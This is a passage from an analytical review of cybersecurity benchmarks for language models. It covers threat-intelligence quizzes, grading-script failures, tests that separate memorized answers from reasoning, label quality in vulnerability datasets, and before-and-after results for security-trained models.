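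These tasks are also easy to train on, because a program can check a CWE number or a CVSS vector (the string that encodes the eight judgements) and reward a model for each correct answer. Minerva trained four open models this way on 16 labelling tasks, and their scores on 12 threat-intelligence benchmarks rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points over the untrained versions. This is good evidence that models can be trained to label records, which matters to a company that wants records labelled. It gives little reason to expect the trained models to search code any better, because the training rewarded them for labelling text.

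### Fresher records

A fixed set of records is more likely to be contaminated as it ages, and it doesn't include new kinds of attack. AthenaBench collects records from the live data feeds of the NVD and ATT&CK, so its maintainers can build a new edition at any time. The first edition uses CVE records published between January and July 2025. Alam and colleagues removed records with identical descriptions, which would have counted the same answer twice, and dropped very short ones. For root cause mapping, they kept only records with one CWE label, so the answer key never gives conflicting labels for a record, although other labels may also be reasonable.

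AthenaBench has 8,100 items in six tasks. Five resemble CTIBench's, and in the sixth the model reads an attack scenario and must pick the right defences from ATT&CK's list of mitigations. The 2025 rows below are the AthenaBench team's own results, and the 2026 rows are from Berriche and colleagues.

| Model | Knowledge | Techniques | Root cause | Mitigations (F1) | Severity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
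| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 75.7 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 5.5 | 82.6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 85.2 | 51.6 | 71.3 | 20.2 | 84.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 92.0 | 76.0 | 71.6 | 32.6 | 85.4 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 91.3 | 68.6 | 71.0 | 40.7 | 85.8 | 33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 92.5 | 82.2 | 73.7 | 60.1 | 88.6 | 47.0 |

AthenaBench concludes that models do well on severity and badly on tasks that need more reasoning. The low scores for mitigations and attribution support the second claim. The high severity scores are due in large part to the scale, which converts the mean error *e* into a percentage as 100 × (1 − *e*/7.7), with a minimum of zero. Qwen3-8B's score of 82.6 corresponds to an average error of 1.3 points, only slightly worse than GPT-5's 1.1. If every true score lay between 5 and 9, a program that always answered 7 without reading anything would score at least 74.

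The technique and mitigation tasks may also contain older material than their dates suggest. They use ATT&CK entries that MITRE created or modified between January 2024 and July 2025, so an old technique qualifies if MITRE edited its page in that period. GPT-5 then rewrote the entries as short attack stories to stop models from matching familiar phrases. The rewriting is a sensible precaution, but the stories are not real incident reports. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a study of incident response in law enforcement, objects that the generated scenarios are too technical for the people who arrive first at an incident.

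New records make it harder for a model to remember a particular answer, but a description from July 2025 still comes from someone who already knew about the bug.

### An analyst's working day

Another criticism of these tests is that they don't resemble analysts' work. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *CyberThreat-Eval* that analysts almost never identify an attacker from multiple-choice options. Their benchmark uses material from Microsoft's threat-intelligence division and follows three stages of the job. The analyst first decides which incoming articles deserve attention (triage), then searches for more information on each incident, and finally drafts a report. A single article can take an analyst several hours.

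To test triage, the researchers had experts rate 488 articles. GPT-4o, working from short descriptions, accepted 99% of the articles the experts wanted, but only 36% of the articles it accepted were wanted. These rates fit a set with 99 wanted articles, of which the model accepted 98, along with 175 unwanted ones. An analyst would then read 273 articles instead of 488 and miss one wanted article, which saves some work but falls well short of automating triage.

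Models did much worse at finding attack techniques in full articles. GPT-4o had a precision of 28% and a detection rate of 23%, which gives an F1 of 0.25, while GPT-4 scored 0.64 on CTI-ATE. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the models and labels differ, but there are good reasons to expect a large gap. CTI-ATE supplies a short description and a list of every valid identifier, whereas a working analyst starts with a long article, much of it irrelevant. The models also made errors that a quiz would be unlikely to reveal. One model mistook the identifier of a source code change for the fingerprint of a malicious file, which would have led an analyst who trusted it to search for a file that didn't exist.

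The models were better at explaining how an incident happened. Their accounts averaged between 3.4 and 4.8 out of 5 on the six criteria. A model graded the accounts, and it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time in a check on about 100 articles. All of these results are for GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models fine-tuned on the company's data, so newer models would probably do better.

Other researchers have tried to make the tasks more realistic. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) turns CTIBench's multiple-choice questions into scenarios such as analysing a suspicious log entry. *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, goes further by giving an agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) a threat report and asking it for a rule that detects the attack. It then tests the rule on data from emulated attacks, which is a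 stronger way to grade because a rule that only sounds right will fail.

CyberThreat-Eval is a far more useful test than CTIBench for a company that wants to automate threat intelligence. But it is no closer to measuring discovery, because the analyst's work starts with an already published article.

### How much of a score comes from the test's software

All of these comparisons depend on the scores being sound. In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues published an audit of eight benchmarks: CTIBench, AthenaBench, CyberMetric, SecEval, SecBench, MMLU's computer security section, the RedSage exam, and SECURE, a set of tests about industrial systems. They ran ten models (two proprietary, four general open and four security-trained) on 23 tasks with a total of 48,662 questions.

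In the audit, the researchers treat a score as the result of five steps: building the dataset, writing a prompt, running the model under certain settings, extracting and marking its answers, and combining the marks. A change at any step can change the score even if the model stays the same. Where possible, the researchers marked the model's original responses again under a different rule, so that any difference had to come from the marking. To test changes to the prompt or settings, they had to generate new responses. They found 15 kinds of failure.

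| Benchmark and model | Score with the original procedure | Score after repair | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric, Gemma-4 | 4.0% | 95.2% | The model copied a placeholder from the prompt instead of giving a letter |
| RedSage exam, Qwen3.6 | 0.0% | 85.9% | The script stopped the model at its first line break, before it had answered |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% | The script requested at most five tokens, which the provider rejected as too few |
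| CTI-RCM, Gemma-4 | 100.0% | 70.9% | The script ignored answers that it couldn't read |

GPT-5.4 never answered a SecEval question in the original run. Its 0.3% score came from stray letters in the provider's error messages, which the script marked as answers. On CTI-RCM, only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses contained a readable CWE number, and both were right. CTIBench's script divided correct answers by readable answers, 2/2, and reported a perfect score. Dividing by all the questions gives 0.2%. With a better prompt and a more flexible way to read the answers, the same model got 70.9%, close to the other models. These cases make it more likely that Phi-3-mini's 5% on CyberMetric in 2024 was a formatting failure.

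Smaller distortions in scores are easier to miss than those that produce 0% or 100%, which a careful evaluator would investigate. CTIBench and AthenaBench extract the CVSS vector from different parts of a response. When Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same CTI-VSP responses, the results differed for 30% of the responses in which at least one rule found a vector. Llama-3.3 scored 44% on CTI-TAA when only correct names counted and 70% when plausible names also counted. On AthenaBench's technique task, changing the prompt style moved a typical model's score by 7 points and one model's by 40.

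To see how this affects rankings, the researchers repaired the procedures and applied the same settings and marking rules wherever the tasks allowed. Of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4 moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. The researchers compared the old and new rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. The correlation was 0.03 for SecEval, −0.47 for the MMLU section and between 0.42 and 0.73 for the other six benchmarks. All four security-trained models fell three to seven places on the MMLU section. When the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, the large shifts nearly always kept the same direction, so they don't depend on a few particular questions.

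The repaired scores are also open to question, because a language model reads and marks the answers, and some of the marking rules, such as whether to give partial credit, are debatable. A second model agreed with 99.6% of the marks, which makes a biased marker less likely. On some tasks, the repairs changed strong models' scores less. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 moved by half a point or less on CTI-MCQ and CTI-RCM, so their results for those two tasks in the CTIBench table are fairly reliable.

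Running more of these tests adds less information than it seems to, because a model that is strong on one task is usually strong on the rest. Berriche and colleagues found that a single underlying dimension accounts for 95% of the variation in scores across the 23 tasks. That figure is high partly because the ten models range from small open ones to some of the most capable, but a model's wins on several of these benchmarks are still not independent pieces of evidence.

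Developers often use these tests to show that training on security text has helped. *MiST* (2026), for example, reports results on two CTIBench tasks and four AthenaBench tasks. Comparing scores from two different papers can't support a claimed gain of three points on CTI-RCM, because the margin of error for a single score on 1,000 records is almost that large, and Llama-3.3 lost three points in the audit with no change to the model. Running both models through the same script is much better, but training can also teach a model to put its answer where the script expects it. Even Minerva's average gain of 15.8 points might include some of this effect. A developer who has kept the raw responses can check by counting how many the script couldn't read before and after training.

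## Experiments that separate recall from reasoning

Even when the grading works, a model may answer correctly by recalling text from training, and different kinds of recall help on different tests. For Heartbleed, the model might have memorized the CVE record, with its identifier, description and severity score. It might have memorized only an association between a product and a type of flaw, such as that OpenSSL's bugs often involve memory errors. Or it might have memorized the vulnerable code, perhaps with the length check that fixed it.

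| What the model remembers | Scores it can inflate | Where it helps little |
|---|---|---|
| The CVE record | Questions about known bugs, weakness labels, severity scores, and searches of old code for a bug that the record describes | Bugs that have no record yet |
| A link between a product and a type of flaw | Labels for vague descriptions, and guesses about what is wrong with a well-known program | Telling a vulnerable function from its fixed version |
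| The vulnerable code and its fix | Verdicts on code fragments, reproduction of described bugs, and searches of old code | Labelling written records |

Attribution tests can also be affected by recall. Alam and colleagues removed the attackers' names from published threat reports, but a model that read the original report in training may recall the name instead of inferring it.

### Before and after the cutoff

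Researchers most often look for recall by comparing a model's scores on items that appeared before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. Alam and colleagues did this for three of the CTIBench tasks. The attribution results below count only exactly correct answers. They published percentages, and the counts in brackets are the ones that reproduce those percentages and add up to 50 reports.

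| Model | Reports from before the cutoff | Reports from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.06% (18 of 31) | 42.10% (8 of 19) |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.06% (18 of 31) | 42.10% (8 of 19) |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.00% (2 of 4) | 43.48% (20 of 46) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 34.61% (9 of 26) | 41.66% (10 of 24) |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.00% (3 of 12) | 28.94% (11 of 38) |

GPT-4's score fell by 16 points, which looks like a lot. The 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups is

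1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p* is the share correct in each group and *n* is the number of reports. For GPT-4 this comes to about 28 points, so the data fit anything from a large benefit of memory to a moderate disadvantage. GPT-3.5's older group has only four reports, which is too few to learn anything from.

Alam and colleagues write that every model except Llama 3 8B did better on the older reports, and conclude that memorization helps to some extent. But Gemini's exact-answer score was 7 points higher on the newer reports. Gemini did better on the older reports only when plausible answers also counted, scoring 76.92% on them and 70.83% on the newer ones.

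GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B both seem to do worse on newer reports, but they were probably tested on the same 31 older and 19 newer ones. If the older reports happen to describe more famous groups, both models would do better on them even without having seen them in training. GPT-3.5 could help settle this, because about 27 of the 31 older reports appeared after its training cutoff. If it also did better on those 27 than on the 19 newest, the older reports are probably just easier. If it did equally well on both sets, memory becomes a better explanation for the other models' drop. Anyone with the answers to individual reports could run this check, which would be more informative than the comparison in the table.

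For attack techniques, Alam and colleagues compared results on 30 malware descriptions from 2024 and 30 older ones. Four of the five models had a slightly lower F1 on the newer malware, with GPT-4 dropping from 0.65 to 0.62. But Gemini's F1 rose by 0.09, more than any other model's fell, and the researchers call the differences generally insignificant.

The comparison for root cause mapping gave the opposite result. The CVE records in CTI-RCM are all from 2024, after the models' cutoffs, so Alam and colleagues also tested the models on records from 2021. Four of the five models did slightly worse on the older records. If they were mostly remembering which CWE label belongs to which record, they should have done better on the 2021 records. Memory may still have helped a little if the 2021 descriptions were vaguer or NIST's analysts labelled them less consistently, but it can't have helped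 much unless the older records were a lot harder.

### Why years are hard to compare

The same problem affects code. For *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) collected about 30,600 Java methods (short named blocks of a program), each with the publication date of its related CVE. They tested models on a sample of 200 methods and compared each model's F1 on the whole sample with its F1 on methods whose CVEs were published after its training cutoff.

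| Model | Stated cutoff | F1, whole sample | F1, after the cutoff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 0.302 | 0.286 |

Szolnoki and Antal report that all four models did better on the newer methods, although their table shows a drop for DeepSeek-v3. They suggest that the older CVEs are harder. That is possible, but with only 200 methods, differences this small could easily be chance. F1 also tends to rise when a larger share of the items are vulnerable, even if the model is no better at telling them apart, so a fair comparison needs the same share of vulnerable methods in both groups.

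The groups should also match in programming language and code base size. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on finding known bugs in real projects. Among bugs in login and permission checks, an average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript bug, but only 3.0 found each C bug. Bugs in larger code bases were also harder to find. If a benchmark's newer items contained more C, scores would fall after the cutoff even for a model with no memory of the older items.

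A cutoff date is also an inexact guide to what a model has seen. People write about a bug for months or years after its disclosure, so a model may have seen very little about a CVE published just before its cutoff. The opposite problem is just as important for open-source software, where the vulnerable code was usually public long before the CVE. Heartbleed's code was in OpenSSL for about two years before the advisory. A model with a cutoff in that period could have been trained on many copies of the function, but not on the news that it was vulnerable. It isn't obvious how much this partial exposure helps, and *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) found that its effects differ between code tasks and ordinary language tasks.

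Test items published after a model's training cutoff are still the best protection against remembered answers, but there are often few of them. *VULPO* (2025), which presents a method for training models to detect vulnerabilities, uses unseen CVEs as evidence that its model has done more than memorize cases. The test has 31 pairs of vulnerable and patched code, and a score on that many items can have a margin of error of almost 18 percentage points.

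### Real, fake and missing identifiers

A CVE identifier contains almost no information about the bug, so a model that can describe the bug from the identifier alone must have remembered the record or looked it up. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 real identifiers from GitHub's database of security advisories and 100 fake ones generated by a script. For each identifier, ChatGPT had to supply a title, the affected product, a severity level, a CWE label, a date and a description.

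One evaluator judged 96% of the results for real identifiers and 97% of those for fake ones to be consistent and believable. But 95% of the descriptions for real identifiers were totally different from the originals, and none were even quite similar. So ChatGPT was nearly always inventing a bug, whether or not the identifier existed. When the researchers asked it whether the fake identifiers were real, it didn't reject any of them.

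The researchers then reversed the task and gave ChatGPT the 100 real advisories, and it returned the correct identifier for 94. This is hard to reconcile with the first result, because a model that knew 94 of these pairs should have produced more than a handful of recognisable descriptions. Some difference is expected, since a description that includes a product and version number is a better cue than an identifier alone, but not one this large.

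A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT copied the identifier from the advisory it was given. The sample advisory that Abdullah and colleagues print begins with a line containing the CVE identifier, and they don't state that they removed this line before asking for the identifier. They also gave ChatGPT the advisories it had invented for the real identifiers. These had no identifier line, and ChatGPT returned the original identifier only once in 100 tries. This result fits the copying explanation, but it would also make sense if ChatGPT did know the real advisories, because the invented ones described different bugs.

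They also do not say which version of ChatGPT they tested between April and June 2024, or whether it could search the web. Web search is an unlikely explanation for the 94%, because it would have helped at least as much with describing a bug from its identifier. The result from the first task is more useful because it suggests that this version of ChatGPT, used in this way, remembered very few CVE records by number.

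Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, asked six models for the eight CVSS judgements on more than 31,000 CVE records published since 2019. They removed the CVE identifiers so that the models couldn't use them to recall the scores. GPT-5 did best, getting 78.99% of the judgements right. Always choosing the most common value for each judgement would have been right 57.40% of the time.

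They tested the effect of including the identifier in the prompt for 1,000 CVEs from 2024. They report a "large but misleading performance increase", which they attribute to models retrieving the known scores. They don't give a figure, so it is unclear how much a careless prompt like this can distort a test.

Memory of the record may not fully explain the increase. GPT-4o, one of the six models, could hardly have remembered records from 2024, since Szolnoki and Antal list its cutoff as October 2023. If its score also rose, something else was helping. One possibility is that the model used the CVE identifier to guess which organisation scored the bug, since organisations that assign identifiers reserve them in blocks and have different scoring habits. An evaluator could separate these explanations by attaching the identifier of a different CVE to each description. A model that retrieves remembered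 scores should then do worse than it does with no identifier.

Removing the identifier doesn't rule out recall, because the description may also be in the training data. Jafarikhah and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that recall alone doesn't explain the results because models do worse when a description lacks important details. Their evidence for this is weak. Part of it comes from asking GPT-4o why it had made certain mistakes, and models often explain their errors in ways that sound plausible but don't give the real cause. They also found no strong relationship between accuracy and a description's length, its information content or the number of organisations and products it names.

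Product associations are harder still to remove. Adding the product's formal name to the prompt made little difference, but most descriptions already name the product. A model might give a WordPress plugin the usual scores for WordPress plugins without making much use of the rest of the description. Replacing the real product with an invented one would show how often this happens.

### Supplying the wrong record

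Another way to test whether a model has memorized a CVE record is to give it a description that contradicts the record. If a model has memorized that CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, its answer should point out that a description of a flaw in a photo-sharing app is wrong. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang, 2025) tested three open models this way, asking how an attacker could exploit each of 500 serious CVEs, 50 from each year from 2016 to 2025. One version of the prompt included the correct description from the NVD, and another included the description of a different CVE, usually one with the same final digits but another year.

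The researchers estimated how much of each answer came from the supplied record. A model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers. The method attributed a token to the record if adding the record to the prompt made it possible to write the token's list as a combination of lists already present. The researchers took these lists from the earliest stage of the model, where a word has much the same list wherever it appears, so the method probably roughly counts the words the answer shares with the record. It can't show whether the model also used memorized information at later stages.

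Measured by shared words, the models drew on the wrong record about as much as on the right one, for both old and new CVEs. If they had known the older records well, they should have resisted false descriptions of bugs from 2016 more than those of bugs from 2025.

One of the CVEs was an SQL injection flaw in a WordPress plugin for sending newsletters. When given no record, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model described a memory bug in VMware ESXi, a program for running virtual machines. VMware has had such bugs, so the model seems to have recalled a real type of flaw and attached it to the wrong CVE number. When given the wrong record, it confidently described a flaw in a different WordPress plugin.

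This experiment has a confound, because models learn to trust material in the prompt and might follow the wrong description even when they know the right answer. To rule this out, the researchers would need to supply wrong descriptions for CVEs that the model can describe correctly without help. The three models are also much smaller than the leading ones, which may remember more records. Even so, the results do not support the idea that models answer questions about supplied descriptions mainly by recalling the record for the identifier.

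### Renamed and rewritten code

To test whether a model is relying on remembered code, researchers usually change the code without changing what it does. For example, they might rename `payload` to `x7` throughout the Heartbleed function. The bug remains, so a model that follows the lengths through the function should still find it, but one that relies on recognising the famous lines may not.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, illustrate the idea with ordinary text. GPT-4o's ability to complete a Shakespeare poem dropped abruptly when they introduced small changes, while its ability to complete a recent BBC article, which it couldn't have seen in training, declined gradually. They then applied the idea to eight open code models, using 19 datasets, six of them about detecting vulnerabilities. They renamed more and more of the variables in each piece of code and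 recorded the average performance *m* at each level. The sensitivity is the largest drop between one level and the next:

sensitivity = max over *j* of (*m*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ₊₁).

On five of the vulnerability datasets, sensitivity was between 0.4 and 0.8. On CVEFixes, which collects real vulnerable code and its fixes, sensitivity stayed below 0.1 for every model. Many researchers had suspected that models memorized CVEFixes, but Djiré and colleagues suggest the models learned general patterns from it instead.

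This result is interesting, but it is limited evidence. As Djiré and colleagues point out, a high sensitivity may only mean that a model understands code poorly and is easily confused by strange names. Chance also raises the figure, because the formula uses the largest drop and each model answered three times at each level. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, one changed answer moves the average by a third.

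Low sensitivity is ambiguous too. A model that does badly on the original code can't score much lower on the altered code. Djiré and colleagues also suggest that a model that has seen the same code very many times may learn to tolerate small changes to it without learning anything more general. Duplication is common in this field. *OpenAnt* (2026), which presents a system for finding vulnerabilities, cites a study of widely used vulnerability datasets in which 17–99% of the samples were duplicates.

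Other experiments change more than names. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes four rewrites of a program's logic, such as reversing a condition and swapping the two branches that follow it. Most models did worse on the rewritten code, but the average drop for one small model, UniXcoder, was 0.1%. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) lists six studies in which performance fell after changes such as renaming, reordering or reformatting. These results are good evidence that many detectors depend on surface features of code, but much weaker evidence that they have memorized particular bugs, because a model could rely on surface features in code it has never seen.

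A single score can also be misleading. In tests of the detection system *LLMxCPG* (2025) on PrimeVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities, rewriting the code lowered precision but raised the detection rate. The system was flagging more code as vulnerable, both correctly and incorrectly. The detection rate alone would suggest that the rewriting had made the system better at finding bugs.

A more demanding test edits the code so that the right answer changes. Suppose an evaluator shows a model the Heartbleed function with its variables renamed, and then the same function with the missing length check added. A model that follows the logic should flag only the first version, while one that has learned to associate this function with a vulnerability will flag both. Djiré and colleagues left edits that change what the code does to future work, but several datasets already contain pairs of vulnerable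 and patched code. *Beyond True or False* (2026) uses pairs from 114 CVEs and also checks whether the model's stated reason matches the real flaw, although a model that remembers the CVE could also recite the right reason.

Remembering safe code can also help a model find bugs. *AttackonCTF* (2026) examines a hardware security competition whose organisers insert bugs into a chip design. An automated detector that could compare the altered design with the original found 83.3% of the bugs, and three that instead retrieved related context found 75.0–77.1%. Because the scores were similar, the researchers asked whether all four were just spotting differences from the original code. Similar scores don't prove a shared method, but the concern applies to any test that plants bugs in famous open-source software. A model that remembers the original might notice a planted line because it differs from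 the code it remembers, and real bugs don't stand out in this way.

### Asking for text that isn't in the prompt

The most direct evidence of recall is a correct answer that a model couldn't have worked out. *Reveree* (2026) studies models on capture-the-flag puzzles that require reverse engineering. The researchers gave models only a puzzle's description, without the program, and asked for the flag (the hidden text).

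On puzzles from picoCTF, a competition for students, Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the flags exactly, which would be 2 out of 27, and got at least four consecutive characters right (a partial match) in 25.9%. GPT-5 had the same rate of partial matches but reproduced no flags exactly. On the NYU-CTF puzzles, no model reproduced a flag or had a partial match rate above 3.3%.

An exact match is close to proof that the puzzle was in the model's training data, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long flag by chance. Partial matches are less convincing. Flags often contain readable phrases about the puzzle, so a model might predict four characters from the description. A missing match proves little, since a model could fail to reproduce the flag but still reproduce a published walkthrough that explains how to get it. The share of flags that a model can reproduce is therefore a minimum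 for the share of puzzles in its training data.

An evaluator could test whether a model has memorised vulnerable code by showing it the start of the heartbeat function and asking for the rest. If the model reproduced the original line by line, including odd variable names, the code was almost certainly in its training data, though the model might not have learned that the code was vulnerable. A model that failed the test might still recognise the function when shown it.

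Statistical tests check for subtler signs of memorization, such as unusually uniform answers, but they may miss contamination that a developer tries to hide. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that contamination can be concealed in models trained to reason at length before answering.

### The charge against each kind of test

Models largely answer multiple-choice exams from memory, but this matters little when the exam is meant to test remembered facts. In the CTIBench study, models generally did better on questions from CWE than on questions from ATT&CK, which changes more often, as expected if they were recalling stable text from training. Memorizing the exam itself, including the letters of the correct answers, would be a more serious problem. Rewording the questions and shuffling the options would help reveal it.

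The case for memorization is weak when a test supplies a CVE description without its identifier and asks for a label. Models had no advantage on the 2021 records, and those in the wrong-record study relied on the text they were given. If the prompt includes the identifier, the score is suspect. For attribution, the evidence slightly favors some memorization, but 50 reports are too few to establish it.

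Models tested on labelled code may be recalling it rather than reasoning about it, a serious concern that remains unproven. *OpenAnt* raises this concern about Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark, two public collections of test programs, because they are probably in the training data. That would give a model the chance to memorize them, but it wouldn't prove that the model did. The renaming experiments show that superficial changes easily confuse many models, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them, whatever the cause.

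The suspicion that a model is recalling a bug rather than finding it by reasoning is strongest when the model searches an old version of a well-known program, such as OpenSSL 1.0.1f, which contains the Heartbleed bug. *RealVuln* (2026) tests scanners on 26 public code repositories that its researchers think were probably in the models' training data. As a partial safeguard, they included 120 pieces of safe code that a scanner might wrongly flag. These would expose a model that remembers only that a file was vulnerable, but not one that remembers the exact line. Some benchmarks of bug reproduction now reduce the risk of recall by using bugs disclosed after the models' training cutoff.

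### Memory as part of expertise

It would be unfair to demand that a model find bugs without using anything it learned about earlier ones, because human experts also rely on bugs they remember. Someone who has studied Heartbleed will look for unchecked lengths in other programs. Djiré and colleagues also cite research suggesting that memorization may be a prerequisite for generalization.

Remembering a pattern is different from remembering an answer. Knowing to check whether a program verifies a length before copying helps a reviewer with code that nobody has reviewed, while knowing that OpenSSL 1.0.1f has a bug in the heartbeat function helps only with that bug. If a human reviewer found Heartbleed today by recalling the advisory, that wouldn't show how well she would do on a library released last week. A fair test of discovery can let a model use everything it remembers, as long as that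 doesn't include the answer.

Finding vulnerabilities in copied code falls between recall and reasoning. Companies often build open-source code into their products and fail to update it. A model that remembers the Heartbleed function could recognise it in a product nobody had checked, and so find a vulnerability the company didn't know about. This would be valuable even though it depends on recall. The model would need to recognise the code after other programmers had renamed and rearranged it. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* found that most of its models did worse on rewritten code, and concluded that they aren't yet reliable for finding such copies.

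## Models trained on security text, scored on quizzes and on code

Developers can test a model before and after security training to check whether a gain on quizzes comes with a gain on code. *MiST* comes closest to doing this. It reports two models' scores on quizzes and labelling tasks, and on PrimeVul, a dataset of real functions that models must classify as vulnerable or not.

### How labelled code gets its labels

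Most builders of such datasets start from the code change that fixed a known vulnerability. They take each function the change touched, label the earlier version "vulnerable" and the later one "safe", and repeat this for thousands of fixes. The method takes little effort, but it can mislabel functions when a change does several things at once. A programmer who adds a missing length check may also tidy up a neighbouring function, which then enters the dataset as vulnerable although nothing was wrong with it.

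*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) merged seven public datasets and found a lot of repetition. CVEfixes had the highest duplication rate, with 54% of its pairs of vulnerable and fixed code repeating other pairs. In 94% of BigVul's pairs, the two versions were identical, probably because the fix never touched most of these functions. Three rounds of cleaning reduced 304,726 pairs to 100,745.

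Duplicates inflate scores because researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test sets. If a function appears twice, one copy may land in each set, and the model is then tested on a function it already saw, with its label, during training. Near-copies cause the same problem. Heartbleed's missing check affected two almost identical functions, one in `d1_both.c` and one in `t1_lib.c`, and a random split could easily separate them.

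PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions, guards against this in several ways. Its builders removed duplicates and split the data by date, so that models train on older code and are tested on newer code. They also focused on fixes that changed only one function, which are less likely to include unrelated edits. According to figures that Li and colleagues cite, 86% of PrimeVul's samples are valid fixes, against 60% for DiverseVul and 25% for BigVul. The focus on single-function fixes may make PrimeVul less realistic, since many real fixes change several functions.

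The last defence is the scoring. PrimeVul pairs each vulnerable function with its fixed version, and a model earns credit only if it judges both correctly. For Heartbleed, the two versions would differ by little more than the length check. A model that calls everything vulnerable gets half of the individual verdicts right but none of the pairs. More generally, suppose a model can't tell the versions apart and calls any function vulnerable with probability *q*, whichever version it sees. If its two answers are independent, it gets a pair right with probability

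*q*(1 − *q*),

which is at most 25%, the score that tossing a coin for each function would earn.

### Wrong labels and poor transfer

Li and colleagues also checked the weakness types in these datasets against the NVD. The CWE labels matched those the NVD gave in December 2024 for 74.83% of PrimeVul's samples, 70.97% of BigVul's and 43.01% of DiverseVul's. They attribute the mismatches largely to outdated or missing annotations. A wrong CWE label affects any test that requires the model to name the weakness, but not a yes-or-no test such as PrimeVul's paired one, because the function may still be vulnerable. Even the NVD's own label can be debatable, as it is for Heartbleed.

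BenchVul is an independent test of how much models really learn from these datasets. It has 50 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions for each of the 25 weakness types that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. Seven reviewers checked a sample of 275 pairs and judged 92% of them correct. The table shows accuracy for UniXcoder, a small code model that did well on most of the datasets. Random guessing would score 50%.

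| Training data | Valid fixes in the dataset | Accuracy on its own test part | Accuracy on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25.0% | 77.6% | 51.9% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36.0% | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| DiverseVul | 60.0% | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| PrimeVul | 86.0% | 54.9% | 64% |
| CleanVul | 90.6% | 66.5% | 69.5% |

The model was right more than three-quarters of the time on BigVul's own test, but barely better than chance on new code. It labelled nearly all the new code vulnerable, which gave it a detection rate of 91% and an F1 of 0.65, slightly below the 0.67 that a program would score by answering "vulnerable" every time.

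The model trained on PrimeVul scored only 54.9% on the dataset's own test, but it did better on BenchVul than the models trained on BigVul or CVEfixes. The low score therefore probably means that PrimeVul's test is hard to pass by exploiting duplicates and other quirks.

The study's best results deserve more caution. Training on TitanVul, the researchers' own cleaned collection, raised accuracy on BenchVul to 76.7%, and adding examples written by language models raised it to 87.4%. But BenchVul also contains examples from the same generating system, used where real ones were too scarce. For hard-coded passwords and keys (CWE-798), the merged datasets had only 21 real samples, so at least 29 of BenchVul's 50 pairs must be synthetic. Adding the synthetic training data raised accuracy on this type from 60% to 83%. The model may have learned to recognise the weakness or learned how this generator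 writes vulnerable code. A test using only real functions would distinguish these explanations.

### MiST before and after training

*MiST* adapts two open Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, in three stages. In the first, called mid-training, each model learns to continue nearly a billion tokens of text, almost all about security. It then trains on example conversations, some about security and many more on general subjects. In the last stage, it learns to prefer better answers over worse ones, using only general examples.

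The larger model gives the cleaner comparison. Its training started from the finished Qwen3-32B, so the table shows scores from before and after that training. The smaller MiST started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, but the developers compare it with the finished Qwen3-8B. The difference in scores therefore mixes the effect of MiST's training with the effect of skipping Qwen's own later training.

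| Test | Qwen3-32B | MiST-32B | Qwen3-8B | MiST-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 68.4% | 82.7% | 58.2% | 79.3% |
| CTIBench, root cause mapping | 65.9% | 76.3% | 53.5% | 73.9% |
| AthenaBench, knowledge | 80.2% | 89.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| AthenaBench, attack techniques | 26.0% | 55.2% | 9.4% | 57.3% |
| AthenaBench, mitigations | 6.3% | 28.3% | 5.5% | 25.7% |
| AthenaBench, attribution | 15.2% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 24.6% |
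| PrimeVul pairs, immediate answer | 4.7% | 8.6% | 2.2% | 10.3% |
| PrimeVul pairs, step-by-step answer | 16.4% | 15.3% | 13.6% | 15.2% |

Security training improved the larger model on every quiz and labelling task in the table, by 9 to 29 points, including 14 points on the multiple-choice quiz. On code, its score rose by about 4 points when it had to answer yes or no immediately. When it was told to reason first, which was the more successful method, its score fell by about 1 point. The PrimeVul test has 870 functions in 435 pairs, so that fall amounts to about five pairs and could easily be chance.

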